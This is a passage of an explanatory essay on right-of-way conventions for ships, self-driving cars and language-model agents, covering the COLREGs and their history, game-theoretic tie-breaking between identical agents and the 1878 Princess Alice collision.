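# Right-of-way conventions for interacting autonomous AI agents and where they fail

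## What a right-of-way convention does

A right-of-way convention is a shared rule that determines which agent goes first in a given kind of conflict and what the other must do. Drivers use one at a crossroads, ships' officers use one at sea, and programmers build them into software whose parts compete for the same file. These rules now matter in practice for artificial agents, because self-driving cars, autonomous ships and programs built on large language models can all meet another agent, sometimes an exact copy of themselves, with nobody there to decide who waits.

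Written priority rules for ships go back to 1840. Governments adopted the current set, the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), in 1972, and it came into force in 1977.

### Two ships and four outcomes

Suppose two motor ships are on open water in clear weather. Ship A is heading north, and Ship B is approaching from the east, heading west at the same speed. They are equally far from the point where their tracks cross, so an officer on A who takes a compass bearing of B every few minutes gets the same figure each time. Ships that draw nearer on an unchanging bearing are likely to collide unless one of them keeps clear, as Briggs and Hamblen (2021) explain in *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited v Nautical Challenge Ltd*, a collision case in the UK Supreme Court.

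Suppose that each ship can either carry on or give way, which here means slowing down or turning to pass behind the other.

| | B carries on | B gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **A carries on** | The ships collide | B passes behind A |
| **A gives way** | A passes behind B | Neither gets past, or the two moves cancel out |

Two of the four outcomes are fine, and it hardly matters for safety which of them occurs. When neither ship gives way, the result is *mutual insistence*, in which each acts as if the other must keep clear.

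The bottom right-hand corner is *mutual yield*, where each officer does something sensible but the ships are still in danger of colliding. If both ships halve their speed, they still reach the crossing point together, only later. If each turns 45 degrees towards the other's stern at the same moment, they end up pointing straight at each other.

Agents that can halt can get stuck in two other ways. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, describe two self-driving cars that meet in a narrow corridor and have to swap places. Either car can pull into a waiting lane at the side to let the other pass. If both sit still, each waiting for the other to move, they are in *deadlock*. If both pull towards the waiting lane, stop, back out and try again at the same time, they are in *livelock*, reacting to each other without making progress,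 like two people side-stepping in a corridor. Either of the bad outcomes in the table can lead to deadlock. Two cars may stand still because each is letting the other through or because each is waiting for the other to clear the road, and a bystander could not easily tell which.

A right-of-way convention picks one of the two good outcomes in advance. Rule 15 of the COLREGs, as printed in *Navigation Rules* (2026) from NOAA, the US ocean agency, applies when two power-driven vessels are crossing and risk colliding. The vessel that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must keep out of the way. A has B to starboard, so A is the *give-way vessel* and must keep clear. B is the *stand-on vessel* and must carry on predictably so that A can avoid it.

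The two officers can work this out without speaking to each other. At night a ship shows a red light on its port (left) side and a green one on its starboard side. In the simple version of the test that the U.S. Coast Guard gives boaters, a boater who sees a red light to starboard gives way. The officer on B sees A's green light and concludes that A must give way.

### Why an arbitrary rule can work

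A rule favouring the left-hand side would be just as safe as one favouring the right if every ship followed it, but ships could collide if some followed one rule and some the other.

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis gave the standard explanation of how a rule can be both arbitrary and binding. He defined a convention as a regularity in behaviour that solves a recurring coordination problem, a situation in which people can coordinate their actions in more than one way that benefits everyone. Everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as the others do, although another regularity would have worked if everyone had followed it instead. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Philosophers have since challenged nearly every clause of the definition, but *Convention for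 One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account, together with the work that followed it, as arguably the received view.

The usual example of a convention is driving on the right, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives one closer to the two ships. A phone call drops, and one of the callers has to ring back. Each would rather the other paid for the call, but would sooner pay than not talk at all. If both ring, both get a busy signal, and if both wait, they don't talk. Drivers succeed by all doing the same thing, whereas the two callers must do different things and disagree mildly about who should do which.

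The COLREGs contain rules of both sorts. When two power-driven ships meet head-on, Rule 14 gives both the same instruction, to turn to starboard (right), so that they pass port side to port side. When they cross, one must keep clear and the other must hold its course and speed, so the rule needs some difference between them to assign the roles. Any difference used this way is a *tie-breaker*, whether it is position, arrival time, a number or a coin toss. Under Rule 15, the ship that has the other on its starboard side keeps clear.

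Some priority rules are much less arbitrary than the starboard rule. Under Rule 18, a power-driven vessel keeps out of the way of a vessel "not under command", meaning one that cannot manoeuvre as the rules require because of some exceptional circumstance. The reverse rule would require a ship with broken steering to keep clear of one that can steer. Several philosophers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree, and the difference matters to anyone building an autonomous agent. A program that reasoned well about ships could probably work out that it should avoid a disabled vessel, but it could not work out the starboard rule, because no reason favours starboard over port. Somebody has to tell it that rule, or it has to learn it from what other ships do.

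The economist Robert Sugden has raised an objection to Lewis that also applies to right of way. Sugden considers two people who both want an object and follow the rule that whoever already holds it keeps it. The rule can be stable if fighting is worse than giving in. But the person who gives in doesn't want the holder to conform, because they would be better off if the holder gave in too. The rule therefore doesn't meet Lewis's definition of a convention.

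Whether a right-of-way rule has the same weakness seems to depend on how much harm it does when both agents yield. At sea, the officer on the give-way ship has good reason to want the other ship to hold its course and speed, since an unexpected turn could undo the officer's manoeuvre, so Lewis's condition is met. But when a program is waiting its turn for a shared file, it may be able to take the file first if the program with priority hesitates. The file rule therefore depends on the harm a clash would do and on any penalty for jumping the queue, and the agents' own interests support it less than they support the rule at sea.

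*Collision Avoidance as a Game of Co-ordination* (1981) applies the same tools to navigation. It argues that the debate over the collision rules sets personal experience against very general mathematics, with no accepted criteria for judging either. As a first step, it proposes a formal statement of what a successful rule of the road must achieve. Lewis's definition suggests two ways such a rule could fail. The two sides may read the same encounter differently, so that each follows the rule as it sees it and they still clash. Or one side may have grounds to doubt that the other will conform, which removes its own reason for conforming.

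### Duties on both ships

Asked who has the right of way on the water, the U.S. Coast Guard replies that the sea rules "do not grant privileges or rights, they impose responsibilities". The everyday phrase "right of way" instead suggests that one party holds an entitlement the other has to respect.

Under Rule 16, the give-way vessel must take "early and substantial action to keep well clear". The stand-on vessel also has a duty, to keep its course and speed. The officer on A, planning to pass behind B, has to know where B will be in ten minutes. If B slows down out of courtesy, A's turn may carry it to where B now is. Lord Justice Farwell, an English judge, explained in 1908 that the stand-on ship holds on "so as to enable the giving-way vessel to keep out of her way", and Briggs and Hamblen quote him with approval.

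Sailors used to call the ship that had to hold its course and speed "privileged" and the ship that had to keep clear "burdened". Healy and Sweeney (1992), in *The Starboard Hand Rule Under the 1972 Collision Regulations*, argue that "privileged" is a misnomer because holding course and speed is just as much a burden as keeping clear. Naval officers had a maxim that it is no privilege to be privileged. U.S. Naval Institute's *Defensive Seamanship* supports this with the older wording of the rule, which required the officer on the privileged ship to hold on until the other ship could no longer prevent a collision by its own action, and to start manoeuvring at that precise instant. An earlier article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1965) explains why courts nevertheless enforced the duty to hold on so firmly. Most collisions happened in crowded or confined waters, often in channels where ships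 had little freedom to turn, so one of the two had to be predictable.

Briggs and Hamblen describe the give-way ship's duty as almost unqualified. The stand-on ship's duty is more limited and no longer applies once the other ship is clearly failing to act, or once avoiding a collision requires both ships to act. Even then, the give-way ship must keep clear. Under Rule 2, the stand-on ship can still be blamed if it does nothing, because no vessel can use the rules to excuse neglecting the precautions an ordinary seaman would take.

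Healy and Sweeney describe a 1976 English judgment on a collision between the *Auriga* and the *Manuel Campos*. The judge accepted that the *Auriga* was the stand-on vessel but still put 60% of the blame on it, partly because its own change of course had created the danger and partly because it did too little once the *Manuel Campos* was plainly not giving way.

There is one exception in American waters. On the Great Lakes, the Western Rivers (mainly the Mississippi system) and some other waters, a power-driven vessel running downstream with the current in a narrow channel has "the right-of-way" over one coming up, presumably because a ship with the current behind it is harder to stop. But the same provision in NOAA's text also requires the downbound vessel to propose how and where the two will pass, and to signal first.

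An agent programmed to treat priority as permission to go first might speed up, swerve or hesitate without breaking its own rule, and the other agent would have to guess what it will do next. If it were programmed to treat priority as a duty to be predictable, it would do none of these things without good cause.

### The agents and how they differ

The agents compared here are ships with crews, autonomous ships, self-driving cars, and *language-model agents*. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses and carries out actions, such as editing files or calling online services.

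There are still few autonomous ships. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for them, under the name maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS). According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a ship counts as autonomous if its technology can control actions without human intervention and has passed verification to do so. The code covers cargo ships and took effect as a voluntary code on 1 July 2026. IMO expects a mandatory version to enter into force in 2032. A human master always keeps overall responsibility, even from ashore.

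These agents differ a good deal in how well they can stop. The Supreme Court case arose from a 2015 collision off Jebel Ali, in the United Arab Emirates, between a container ship and a laden tanker, the *Alexandra 1*. The tanker was moving at 2.3 knots when its engines went full astern about two minutes before the impact, and a minute later it was moving at 2.5 knots. A car in a narrow street can stop in seconds and stay stopped, so two cars that fail to settle which goes first are more likely to block the road than to crash. A language-model agent can pause between actions with almost no disadvantage to itself. But if it pauses while holding a file that other agents need, it delays them, and if it fails to pause, it may overwrite another agent's work.

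Ships, cars and language-model agents also differ in how they can communicate. Ships have lights, whistles and radio. Cars have indicators and brake lights, and can show intent by edging forward or hanging back. Language-model agents can exchange whole sentences if someone has given them a channel, but writing "you go first" does not commit an agent to waiting.

Ships' officers come from many countries, but they all learn the same collision rules, so each can reasonably assume that the other knows them. A self-driving car may meet a car from another company that behaves differently, or one running the same software as its own. Qi and colleagues argue that agents of different design may commit to incompatible plans, while identical agents in a symmetrical position will make the same choice at the same moment, even when the situation requires them to take different roles. They cite reports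 of several cars from a single company getting stuck together at narrow intersections and in parking lots. An agent can't generally know beforehand which kind of partner it will meet. Language-model agents face the same uncertainty, since two of them may be copies of one model working under different instructions.

Qi and colleagues point out that fixed priority rules fail as soon as the other agent follows different ones. Instead of proposing a better rule, they would have an agent keep both workable outcomes open and let the other agent's movements determine which one happens, much as human drivers often do. Their guarantee covers two agents and requires the other one to be willing to settle for one of the workable outcomes. Within those limits, their approach is a serious alternative to a written rule, so the case for written rules has to be made separately for ships, cars and programs.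 For each, we need to ask when agents need an explicit priority rule and how such rules fail once agents have one.

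## Why identical agents need something to tell them apart

Qi and colleagues show the problem in its simplest form with two identical robots that stand in the middle of a room and both need to recharge. One charging bay is to the left and another to the right, each with space for one robot. Whichever bay the robots' program picks, both robots go there and get in each other's way. A cleverer program doesn't help as long as both robots run it, see the same things and choose at the same moment.

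### The symmetry argument

Suppose two agents run the same deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input. If they start in a symmetrical situation, they receive the same input and choose the same action. Their new situation is then symmetrical too, so they again receive the same input and choose the same action. This repeats at every step, so one agent never goes while the other waits.

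Computer scientists study this as the leader election problem, in which a group of identical processors must end up with exactly one in a special role. Angluin (1980), in *Local and Global Properties in Networks of Processors*, proved the first impossibility results for networks whose processors have no names. Aspnes, in *Leader election*, gives the classic case, in which processors connected in a ring cannot elect a leader unless they start with distinct identities.

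A course chapter that is also called *Leader Election* shows why the processors can't settle the matter by sending each other messages. Processors in the same state send the same messages, so they receive the same messages, do the same computation and finish the round in the same state. This is true even if they know how many there are.

Letting the processors act at different times doesn't guarantee that the symmetry breaks either. Fokkink considers this case for a ring in *Leader Election for Anonymous Networks*. Whenever one processor can take a step, the others can take the same step in turn, after which the ring is symmetrical again. Lucky timing may break the symmetry, but no algorithm is guaranteed to finish.

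In many real encounters, identical agents can be told apart by their positions. *Leader Election for Anonymous Asynchronous Agents in Arbitrary Networks* (Dereniowski and Pelc, 2012) studies identical agents that move around an unlabelled network, where only differences in starting position can separate them. Two crossing ships differ in position even if they run the same software, since one sees the other to port and the other sees it to starboard. Two ships meeting head-on have no such difference, but they don't need different roles because both can turn to starboard. Symmetry becomes a problem when only one agent can go first, as in a corridor one car wide.

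### What happens when agents guess

An obvious solution is for each agent to choose at random whether to go or yield. Suppose an agent gets 1 for going while the other yields, and 0 for yielding while the other goes. If both yield, each gets −1 for the delay. If both go, they crash and each gets −20.

Let p be the probability that the other agent goes. Going is then worth (1 − p) − 20p = 1 − 21p, and yielding is worth −(1 − p) = p − 1. If both agents always went or both always yielded, either would do better if it alone switched. So identical agents can be in equilibrium, with neither able to gain by changing its own behaviour, only if they choose randomly between going and yielding. They will do this only if the two options are worth the same, which happens when p = 1/11.

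In this *mixed equilibrium*, both agents yield at once 82.6% of the time (10/11 × 10/11), exactly one goes 16.5% of the time, and they crash 0.8% of the time. Each averages −0.91, hardly better than the −1 it would get if both always yielded. A company that owned both agents could instead program each to go with the probability that works best for the pair, about 7%, but this would raise the average only to −0.90.

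If a crash costs C instead of 20, each agent goes with probability 2/(C + 2).

| Cost of a crash | Chance that each agent goes | Both yield | One goes | Crash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 25% | 50% | 25% | −0.50 |
| 20 | 1/11 | 82.6% | 16.5% | 0.8% | −0.91 |
| 200 | 1/101 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.01% | −0.99 |

Raising the penalty for a crash makes crashes rarer, but it also makes it more common for both agents to yield. *Correlated equilibrium*, a set of notes on game theory, has a similar game in which the penalty for a crash is 100, and both players stop about 98% of the time. Designers who respond to a crash by making every agent more cautious should therefore expect more standoffs like those robotaxis have had.

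### Correlated equilibrium

A coin toss that both agents can see does much better. On heads one agent goes, and on tails the other does. They never crash or both yield, and each averages 0.5.

Neither agent has a reason to disobey the coin. An agent whose turn it is to go knows that the other will yield, so it gets 1 by going and would get −1 by yielding. An agent whose turn it is to yield gets 0 by yielding and would get −20 by going. Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, introduced the general idea, now called *correlated equilibrium*. Players receive related signals from outside the game, and none of them gains by departing from the action that goes with their own signal. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Correlated Equilibrium*, use a traffic light as their example and count fairness among its benefits. The coin also mainly adds fairness here,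 because a rule that always sent the same agent first would earn the pair just as much in total, but the other agent would never get more than 0.

The two players can coordinate even if they see different signals. In a crossing under the starboard rule, the officers see each other on opposite sides, so each can tell from the other's bearing which ship should give way, as drivers can from a traffic light. Over many crossings, a ship presumably meets others on each side about equally often, so the rule is also roughly fair.

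### Choosing a tie-breaker

Both agents must be able to read a good tie-breaker correctly, and it must never give them the same role. Position often meets these requirements, and agents that can see each other can use it without exchanging messages. Kemp's 1973 doctoral thesis, *Factors in the Prevention of Collisions at Sea*, describes several frames of reference that could distinguish two ships, including the wind, the compass, the bearing of one ship from the other, and lines on a chart. One proposal would have required the ship to the south or east to keep clear, but it was never popular enough to become a rule.

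Position is an unreliable way to tell agents apart when they are almost equally close to the space they both need. Qi and colleagues simulated two cars that both followed the rule that the car closer to the narrow stretch goes first. The cars got past each other in 76% of runs. The failures came when they were nearly the same distance away, so that noise and delay could make them disagree about which was closer.

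Giving each agent a fixed number can settle which of any two goes first, provided that no two agents share a number and each can learn the other's. Kemp describes an early naval rule that used rank in this way, with a junior officer's ship giving way to a senior officer's. It suited a fleet, but merchant ships of different nations would have had trouble establishing who outranked whom. Fixed priority can also be inefficient. When Qi and colleagues simulated two robot arms sorting cubes across a shared table, with one arm always taking priority, the arms finished the task in only 11 of 20 trials. The lower-priority arm had to wait even when it was better placed to move, and if something held up the higher-priority arm, both stopped.

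Giving priority by arrival time shares out the waiting more fairly. It suits software especially well, because a single program that controls access to a file can order requests as they come in. Two cars at a junction have no shared program to do this, so each has to judge for itself which got there first, and if they arrive together they need another tie-breaker.

Identical agents can break a tie by waiting for random lengths of time, without a referee or a difference in position. Early Ethernet networks used a version of this called exponential backoff when two computers transmitted at once. After the first clash, each computer waits for 0 or 1 time slots, chosen at random, so they clash again with probability 1/2. If they do, they choose from four slots, with a 1/4 chance of another clash, then from eight, and so on. The chance that they are still clashing falls to 1/8 after two rounds,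 1/64 after three and 1/32,768 after five. If they kept choosing from two slots, the chance after five rounds would be 1/32.

On average, two agents need about 1.6 rounds to separate. That is fine for computers, which can easily resend a garbled message, but two ships can't keep repeating a near miss until their delays differ. The delays must also be independent. Two copies of a program that start their random-number generators from the same value will draw the same delays every time, so the symmetry argument applies again.

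Negotiation has the same weakness. Two copies may both write "you go first", both accept, and both set off. They can settle who goes first only if one message arrives earlier than the other or differs from it in some way. Language-model agents usually have some randomness in their output, so copies can behave differently, but nothing ensures that they take different roles. Researchers have tested this problem with the dining philosophers, a classic puzzle about sharing forks. Qi and colleagues add that delays and ambiguous protocols can disrupt negotiation, particularly between agents of different design.

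### Letting small differences grow

Physical agents are never in exactly the same situation. One sensor reads slightly high, or one motor starts a moment sooner. Qi and colleagues propose amplifying such differences instead of using fixed rules.

In the charging example, each robot keeps a number, which they call its opinion. A positive opinion means that it favours the left bay, and a negative one that it favours the right. If z₁ and z₂ are the two robots' opinions, z₁ changes at the rate

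−3z₁ + 3 tanh(3(z₁ − z₂)),

and z₂ follows the same formula with the two opinions swapped. The −3z₁ part pulls the opinion back towards zero. The other part pushes it away from the other robot's opinion, and since tanh is a curve that levels off at 1 and −1, the push has a limit. While the opinions are close together the push wins, and the gap between them doubles roughly every 0.05 units of time. One opinion ends up near 1 and the other near −1, so the robots go to different bays.

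The symmetry argument still holds. If the two opinions are exactly equal, the push is zero, so both opinions shrink to zero and stay there, and both robots choose the left bay. The guarantee therefore covers only "almost every" starting point. In practice, a tiny amount of noise is enough to break the tie.

Each robot estimates the other's opinion by observing how it moves, so the robots don't have to communicate their opinions. The method depends on that estimate being good enough.

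Qi and colleagues also prove when the method works. For each way the other agent might lean, an agent needs an action that fits everything a cooperative partner might do while leaning that way. This condition is necessary and sufficient when the partner has already decided. If the partner is adapting too, the two agents' reactions must also be compatible. Two agents that each try to differ from the other will settle, but an agent that tries to differ will never settle with one that tries to match. The opinions also have to settle before the next decision.

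The method did very well in simulation. A car joining a motorway merged safely in all 100 trials with cars that held a random fixed speed and in all 100 with cars that adapted. Two robot arms finished their task in all 20 trials, compared with 11 under fixed priority and 3 with no coordination. The arm that passed above the other on the first crossing passed below it on the second, so neither had a permanent role. In the narrow corridor, cars using the method succeeded in all 100 runs with each type of partner, while cars using the closer-goes-first rule succeeded only 48–65% of the time against a car that had already committed to a plan. In a fleet of ten, every car reached its destination without getting stuck, although the simulation assumed that each car met at most one other at a time.

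Qi and colleagues' method removes the need to decide in advance who goes first, but both agents still need the same list of acceptable outcomes, the same way of sorting actions into leanings, and reactions that fit together. They compare this shared knowledge to "the traffic conventions that drivers learn from experience", so the method is coordination without fixed rules, as they describe it, only in a limited sense. In the corridor trials, each car using the method also drew its initial bias independently, which gave two such cars a random tie-breaker from the start.

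### Could agents do without a rule?

Pedestrians seem to avoid collisions without formal rules. Kemp, who did not assume that ships need collision rules, pointed to people crossing a railway concourse at rush hour, who walk quickly in many directions but rarely collide. Kemp thought that they mostly react to one another's movements without thinking, but based this on casual observation and said that the topic deserved more serious study.

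Even if Kemp was right, pedestrians have an easier problem than ships. A bump does little harm, so pedestrians are closer to the top row of the table, where even random choices succeed half the time. If they fail, they can stop and try again a second later.

Kemp also estimated how well ships avoid each other in the Dover Strait, by working out how many would collide if they moved like the molecules of a gas, in random directions and without ever dodging. For n ships of length L and width b, moving at speed v in an area A, the expected number of collisions per hour is

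n(n − 1)v(4L/π + 2b) / 2A.

Kemp estimated how often ships would collide if they moved at random, assuming 24 ships in an area of 400 square miles, each 75 metres by 14 and moving at 12.5 knots. The estimate was 0.58 collisions an hour, or 5,063 a year. The actual figure around 1971 was about four a year, roughly a thousandth of that. Kemp warned that the rules aren't necessarily the reason, since pedestrians without rules appear to do about as well compared with random movement. The gap is good evidence that ships avoid each other, but it can't separate the effect of the rules from that of lookouts, traffic lanes and common sense.

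Kemp's experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the rules. Merchant Navy officers and cadets, who knew the collision rules, and novices, who did not, steered a simulated 10,000-ton ship by radar at the City of London Polytechnic. The novices were clerical workers and polytechnic staff. In the head-on and crossing trials, the other ship always held its course and speed. The rules were those in force before the 1972 revision.

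When the ships were exactly head-on, all 12 trained participants turned to starboard. Of the 13 novices, eight turned to starboard and five to port, a split that chance could easily produce. If the novices had been paired with one another, 40 of the 78 possible pairs would have turned towards the same stretch of water. The rule helps here because the situation is symmetrical and offers no other basis for choosing which way each ship should turn.

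The result reversed when the ships were on parallel tracks one nautical mile apart and would have passed safely, starboard to starboard, if neither had acted. All seven novices in this encounter held course or turned away. Half of the 12 trained participants turned away, but the other half turned to starboard, across the other ship's path, presumably because they treated the meeting as head-on. Kemp paired the trained participants on paper and found that 36 of the 66 pairs would have made conflicting turns. The number fell to 20 with the tracks half a mile apart and to three at two miles. For encounters like these, Kemp thought the existing rules "worse than no rules at all". The samples are small, but the difference between the groups is hard to attribute to chance.

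In the crossing trials, when the other ship came from starboard, 23 of 24 officers turned to starboard to pass behind it. When it came from port, making the officer's own ship the stand-on vessel, 11 officers took quick action, mostly by turning to port, and 12 slowed down or turned to starboard. The more experienced officers tended to choose the quicker manoeuvres, and all 15 novices chose them too. Kemp concluded that knowing the rules had again made people less predictable. But in this second trial the other ship had broken the rules by not giving way, so the trial mainly measured what officers do when a convention has already failed.

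The novices were also less well coordinated than their consistency suggests. With the other ship to starboard, nine of 14 turned to pass behind it, one slowed down to do so, and four sped up to pass ahead. With it to port, ten of 15 turned to pass behind and five sped up. The novices mostly did what came naturally, which on both sides was often to give way. Pairing each novice in one group with each in the other on paper, as Kemp did for the parallel tracks, gives 210 combinations. In 100 of these, both ships try to pass behind each other, so their moves tend to cancel out, and in 20 both speed up to pass ahead. In only 90 does one ship aim to pass ahead and the other behind.

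## How the sea rules moved from one duty for both ships to different duties

Before steam, sailors used the wind to decide which ship should give way. A ship is on the starboard tack when the wind blows over its starboard side, and on the port tack when it blows over its port side. When two ships on opposite tacks were about to cross, the one on the port tack kept clear and the other held its course. Kemp found this rule in Royal Navy signal books from before 1780. In 1808 Richard Hall Gower called it universal among seamen, but complained that warships sometimes ignored it because they did not pay for the damage.

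Sailors seem to have had no written rule for most other meetings. Kemp suggests that they needed one for ships on opposite tacks because these approach each other fastest and neither can manoeuvre better. In other meetings, one ship usually had more freedom, for instance because it was running with the wind, and sailors expected that ship to act. So they used the arbitrary rule only when they had no better reason to choose between the ships.

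A steamship can head in any direction whatever the wind, so this tie-breaker was no use to steamers. *Revisiting the Lessons of the Early Steering and Sailing Rules* (Crosbie, 2008) cites evidence that early steamship captains coped without it, and that the faster ship always changed course to pass behind the other. But local rules conflicted. Steamers kept to the port side of the Mersey and the starboard side of the Thames, according to *The Colregs and the Princess Alice* (Kemp, 2007). In 1831 a House of Commons committee recommended that steamers meeting bow to bow should both turn to port.

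### The same order for both ships

In October 1840 Trinity House, the corporation that runs England's lighthouses, published a rule for two steamships on different courses that risked colliding. Each had to turn to starboard, so that they passed port side to port side. Sailors called this the "larboard helm" or "port helm" rule, larboard being the old word for port. *A Note on Helm Orders After the Coming of Steam* (Crosbie, 2012) explains that helm orders referred to the tiller, and pushing the tiller to port turns the ship to starboard.

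Trinity House could not make law, but the courts took its rules as evidence of how a competent seaman behaved. Parliament made port-to-port passing compulsory for steamers in an Act of 1846, with a fine of up to £50. That Act left out the order to turn to starboard. An Act of 1851 restored the order and also covered sailing ships, overriding the old tack rule. Kemp reports a suggestion that Parliament included sailing ships by mistake.

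The rule was attractive because nobody had to tell the two ships apart. In 1840 steamers did not yet carry coloured sidelights, so at night an officer could see another ship without knowing which way it was heading. Crosbie traces the rule to this lack of lights. In the late 1850s the Board of Trade, the government department responsible for shipping, still made a similar argument. In darkness or thick weather, it said, an officer could not be sure whether the other ship was under sail or steam, or which tack it was on, so a rule that depended on knowing would lead to mistakes and lost time.

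Giving both ships the same order works only if both can safely carry it out at once. When an American committee was redrafting the country's inland rules in the late 1970s, someone jokingly proposed that any vessels that met should "immediately stop and wait for the other to pass". According to the U.S. Naval Institute article that records the proposal, this would probably prevent all collisions. It would also leave every pair of ships in deadlock. Having both ships turn to starboard avoids the deadlock and works well when they meet exactly head-on.

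### How the 1840 rule failed

Ships meeting at other angles could both obey the rule and still collide. In Kemp's example, two ships moving at 10 and 15 knots will collide in 30 minutes if neither turns. Each turns to starboard, as the rule required, which doubles their closing speed, and they collide in 15 minutes instead.

The following example fits these figures. The slower ship is heading north. The faster ship is 2.7 nautical miles away on a bearing of 150 degrees, behind the slower ship and to its right, and is steering about 10 degrees to the left of north. If both hold their courses, they collide in half an hour. If the slower ship turns 59 degrees to starboard and the faster one turns 22 degrees, they collide in a quarter of an hour. If both instead turn 30 degrees at the same moment, they miss each other by more than a mile. But the rule fixed the direction of the turn and not its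 size, and neither officer could know how far the other would turn.

The rule could also turn a safe passing into a collision, as a Captain Drew told a parliamentary committee in 1860. Two steamers might be approaching on parallel tracks, each with the other a little to its right, so they would pass starboard side to starboard side with room to spare. The officer on one ship sees no danger and holds course. The officer on the other is less sure and turns to starboard to be safe, which takes the ship across the first one's path, and they collide. Drew pointed out that the collision then "becomes a justification for concluding that there was danger". A court that reasoned this way would blame the ship that held its course for not turning.

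The ships would have passed safely if neither officer had seen danger, and could have turned in time to pass port to port if both had seen it early enough. The rule therefore depended on two people judging the risk the same way without consulting each other. The trained officers in Kemp's parallel-track trials were still evenly divided more than a century later.

The courts made matters worse by severely censuring any captain who had not turned to starboard. Captains responded by turning to starboard in every encounter, whether or not it helped, so that they would not be at fault in a collision. Judges softened the effect for sailing ships crossing at a wide angle by going back to the old tack rule, but steamers had no older rule to go back to. In 1860 the committee that heard Drew called the rule of the road "most unsatisfactory".

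### The rules of 1863

The Board of Trade drafted a new set of rules by the end of 1860 and sent it to the French government the following May. The draft had no rule for crossing steamships and left the matter to the judgement of those in charge. France proposed that the ship with the other on its starboard side should keep out of the way, as today's Rule 15 still requires. Britain accepted the change, and the rules came into operation in June 1863. More than thirty maritime states had adopted them by the end of 1864.

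| Encounter | Duty under the 1863 rules |
|---|---|
| Two steamships meeting end-on or nearly end-on | Both turn to starboard |
| Two steamships crossing | The ship with the other to starboard keeps clear |
| A steamship and a sailing ship | The steamship keeps clear |
| One ship overtaking another | The overtaking ship keeps clear |
| Two sailing ships meeting end-on or nearly end-on | Both turn to starboard |
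| Two sailing ships crossing, wind on different sides | The ship with the wind on its port side keeps clear, unless it is sailing close to the wind and the other is not |
| Two sailing ships crossing, wind on the same side or one with the wind behind it | The ship nearer the wind keeps clear |

Except in the two end-on cases, the new rules specified which ship had to give way, but not how. That ship could turn either way, slow down or stop, while the other had to keep its course. This removed the difficulty in Kemp's example, because only one ship now turned and its officer could plan around the other's track.

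Giving the ships different duties also made disagreement about danger less harmful. If the give-way officer sees a risk and the stand-on officer does not, the give-way ship turns and the stand-on ship carries on, as its officer intended anyway. Disagreement is dangerous mainly when the give-way officer misses a real risk. Under the port helm rule, either officer could cause a collision by judging differently from the other.

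At first, the stand-on ship had to keep its course but not its speed. Another article required every steamship, including a stand-on one, to slow down when approaching a ship it might collide with. An officer on the give-way ship who aimed to pass behind the stand-on ship could therefore find it further back than expected. The duty to keep speed as well as course came into force only in 1897.

The crossing rule also required officers to know how the other ship was heading. Steamers had carried coloured sidelights since 1848, and an Admiralty notice extended them to sailing ships in 1858. An officer could now tell at night which ship had to keep clear, which greatly weakened the old argument for giving both ships the same duty. Kemp is still struck by how quickly the Board of Trade dropped its objections to such rules, with almost no public explanation.

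### Why the head-on rule survived

The crossing rule can't assign roles to two ships that meet exactly head-on, since neither has the other to starboard. Kemp calls this case "the last refuge of the old larboard helm rule".

Thomas Gray, a Board of Trade official, defended the rule in a popular pamphlet of 1867. He argued that the only alternative was for both ships to turn to port, which would be no simpler and no more effective. That is a good argument for ships meeting end-on, but Gray argued that turning to starboard was therefore also right for ships meeting *nearly* end-on. Kemp objects that this brings back Drew's problem, since ships meeting nearly end-on may be about to pass safely, and one officer may see a risk where the other does not.

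The Board of Trade knew that captains still turned to starboard too readily, and it printed a warning on the cover of its edition of the new rules: "The reckless use of port helm leads to collision." After a disastrous collision between the *Amazon* and the *Osprey* in 1867, the government added explanatory clauses in 1868 to limit when the head-on rule applied. The rule did not apply to ships that would pass clear if both held their courses. By day, it applied only if each ship saw the other's masts in line, or nearly in line, with its own. By night, each had to see both of the other's sidelights. If both ships showed each other green, or both showed red, they were not meeting head-on. Gray had already put this into verse for sailors to memorise: "Green to green or red to red, / Perfect safety, go ahead."

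The clauses gave officers something to look for, but to apply the test, each officer still had to know what the other could see. Philip Colomb, a naval officer who had long campaigned against the port helm rule, complained in 1885 that such a rule "requires an improbability to set it into motion". Two officers who could not hear each other had to agree both that they were meeting end-on and that they risked colliding.

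### The *Princess Alice*

The 1863 rules replaced the port helm rule and also dropped a rule that had worked, the requirement, in force since the 1846 Act, that steamers keep to the starboard side in rivers and narrow channels. In 1876 a joint committee recommended restoring it, but the government did not do so until 1880.

On the evening of 3 September 1878, the paddle steamer *Princess Alice* was heading up the Thames towards London with about 700 people on board, according to Kemp's account. The *Bywell Castle*, a much larger coal ship, was heading downriver without cargo. Between them was a right-angled bend at Tripcock Point, on the south bank. The *Princess Alice* was making about 10 knots over the ground and the *Bywell Castle* about 6, so when they sighted each other a mile apart, they had less than four minutes before they met.

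Thomas Harrison, master of the *Bywell Castle*, saw a red light and turned to starboard, towards the south bank. William Grinstead, master of the *Princess Alice*, turned to port, also towards the south bank. The *Bywell Castle* struck the *Princess Alice* near its starboard paddle box, and the *Princess Alice* sank in about four minutes. Kemp puts the deaths at around 600. Royal Museums Greenwich, in *Did the polluted waters of the Thames contribute to Britain's worst inland waterway tragedy?*, gives about 640 and notes that nobody knows the exact number.

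Kemp offers a plausible account of why the *Princess Alice* turned to port but admits that we will never know, because Grinstead died. Kemp thinks Grinstead was probably already on the south side and meant to stay there round the bend, where the distance was shorter and the tide against the ship was weaker. Grinstead had probably seen the *Bywell Castle*'s green light and may have expected to pass green to green, as in Gray's rhyme. A big ship would normally keep to the deep water in midstream, and in the dark Grinstead could not have seen that the *Bywell Castle* was empty and didn't need deep water.

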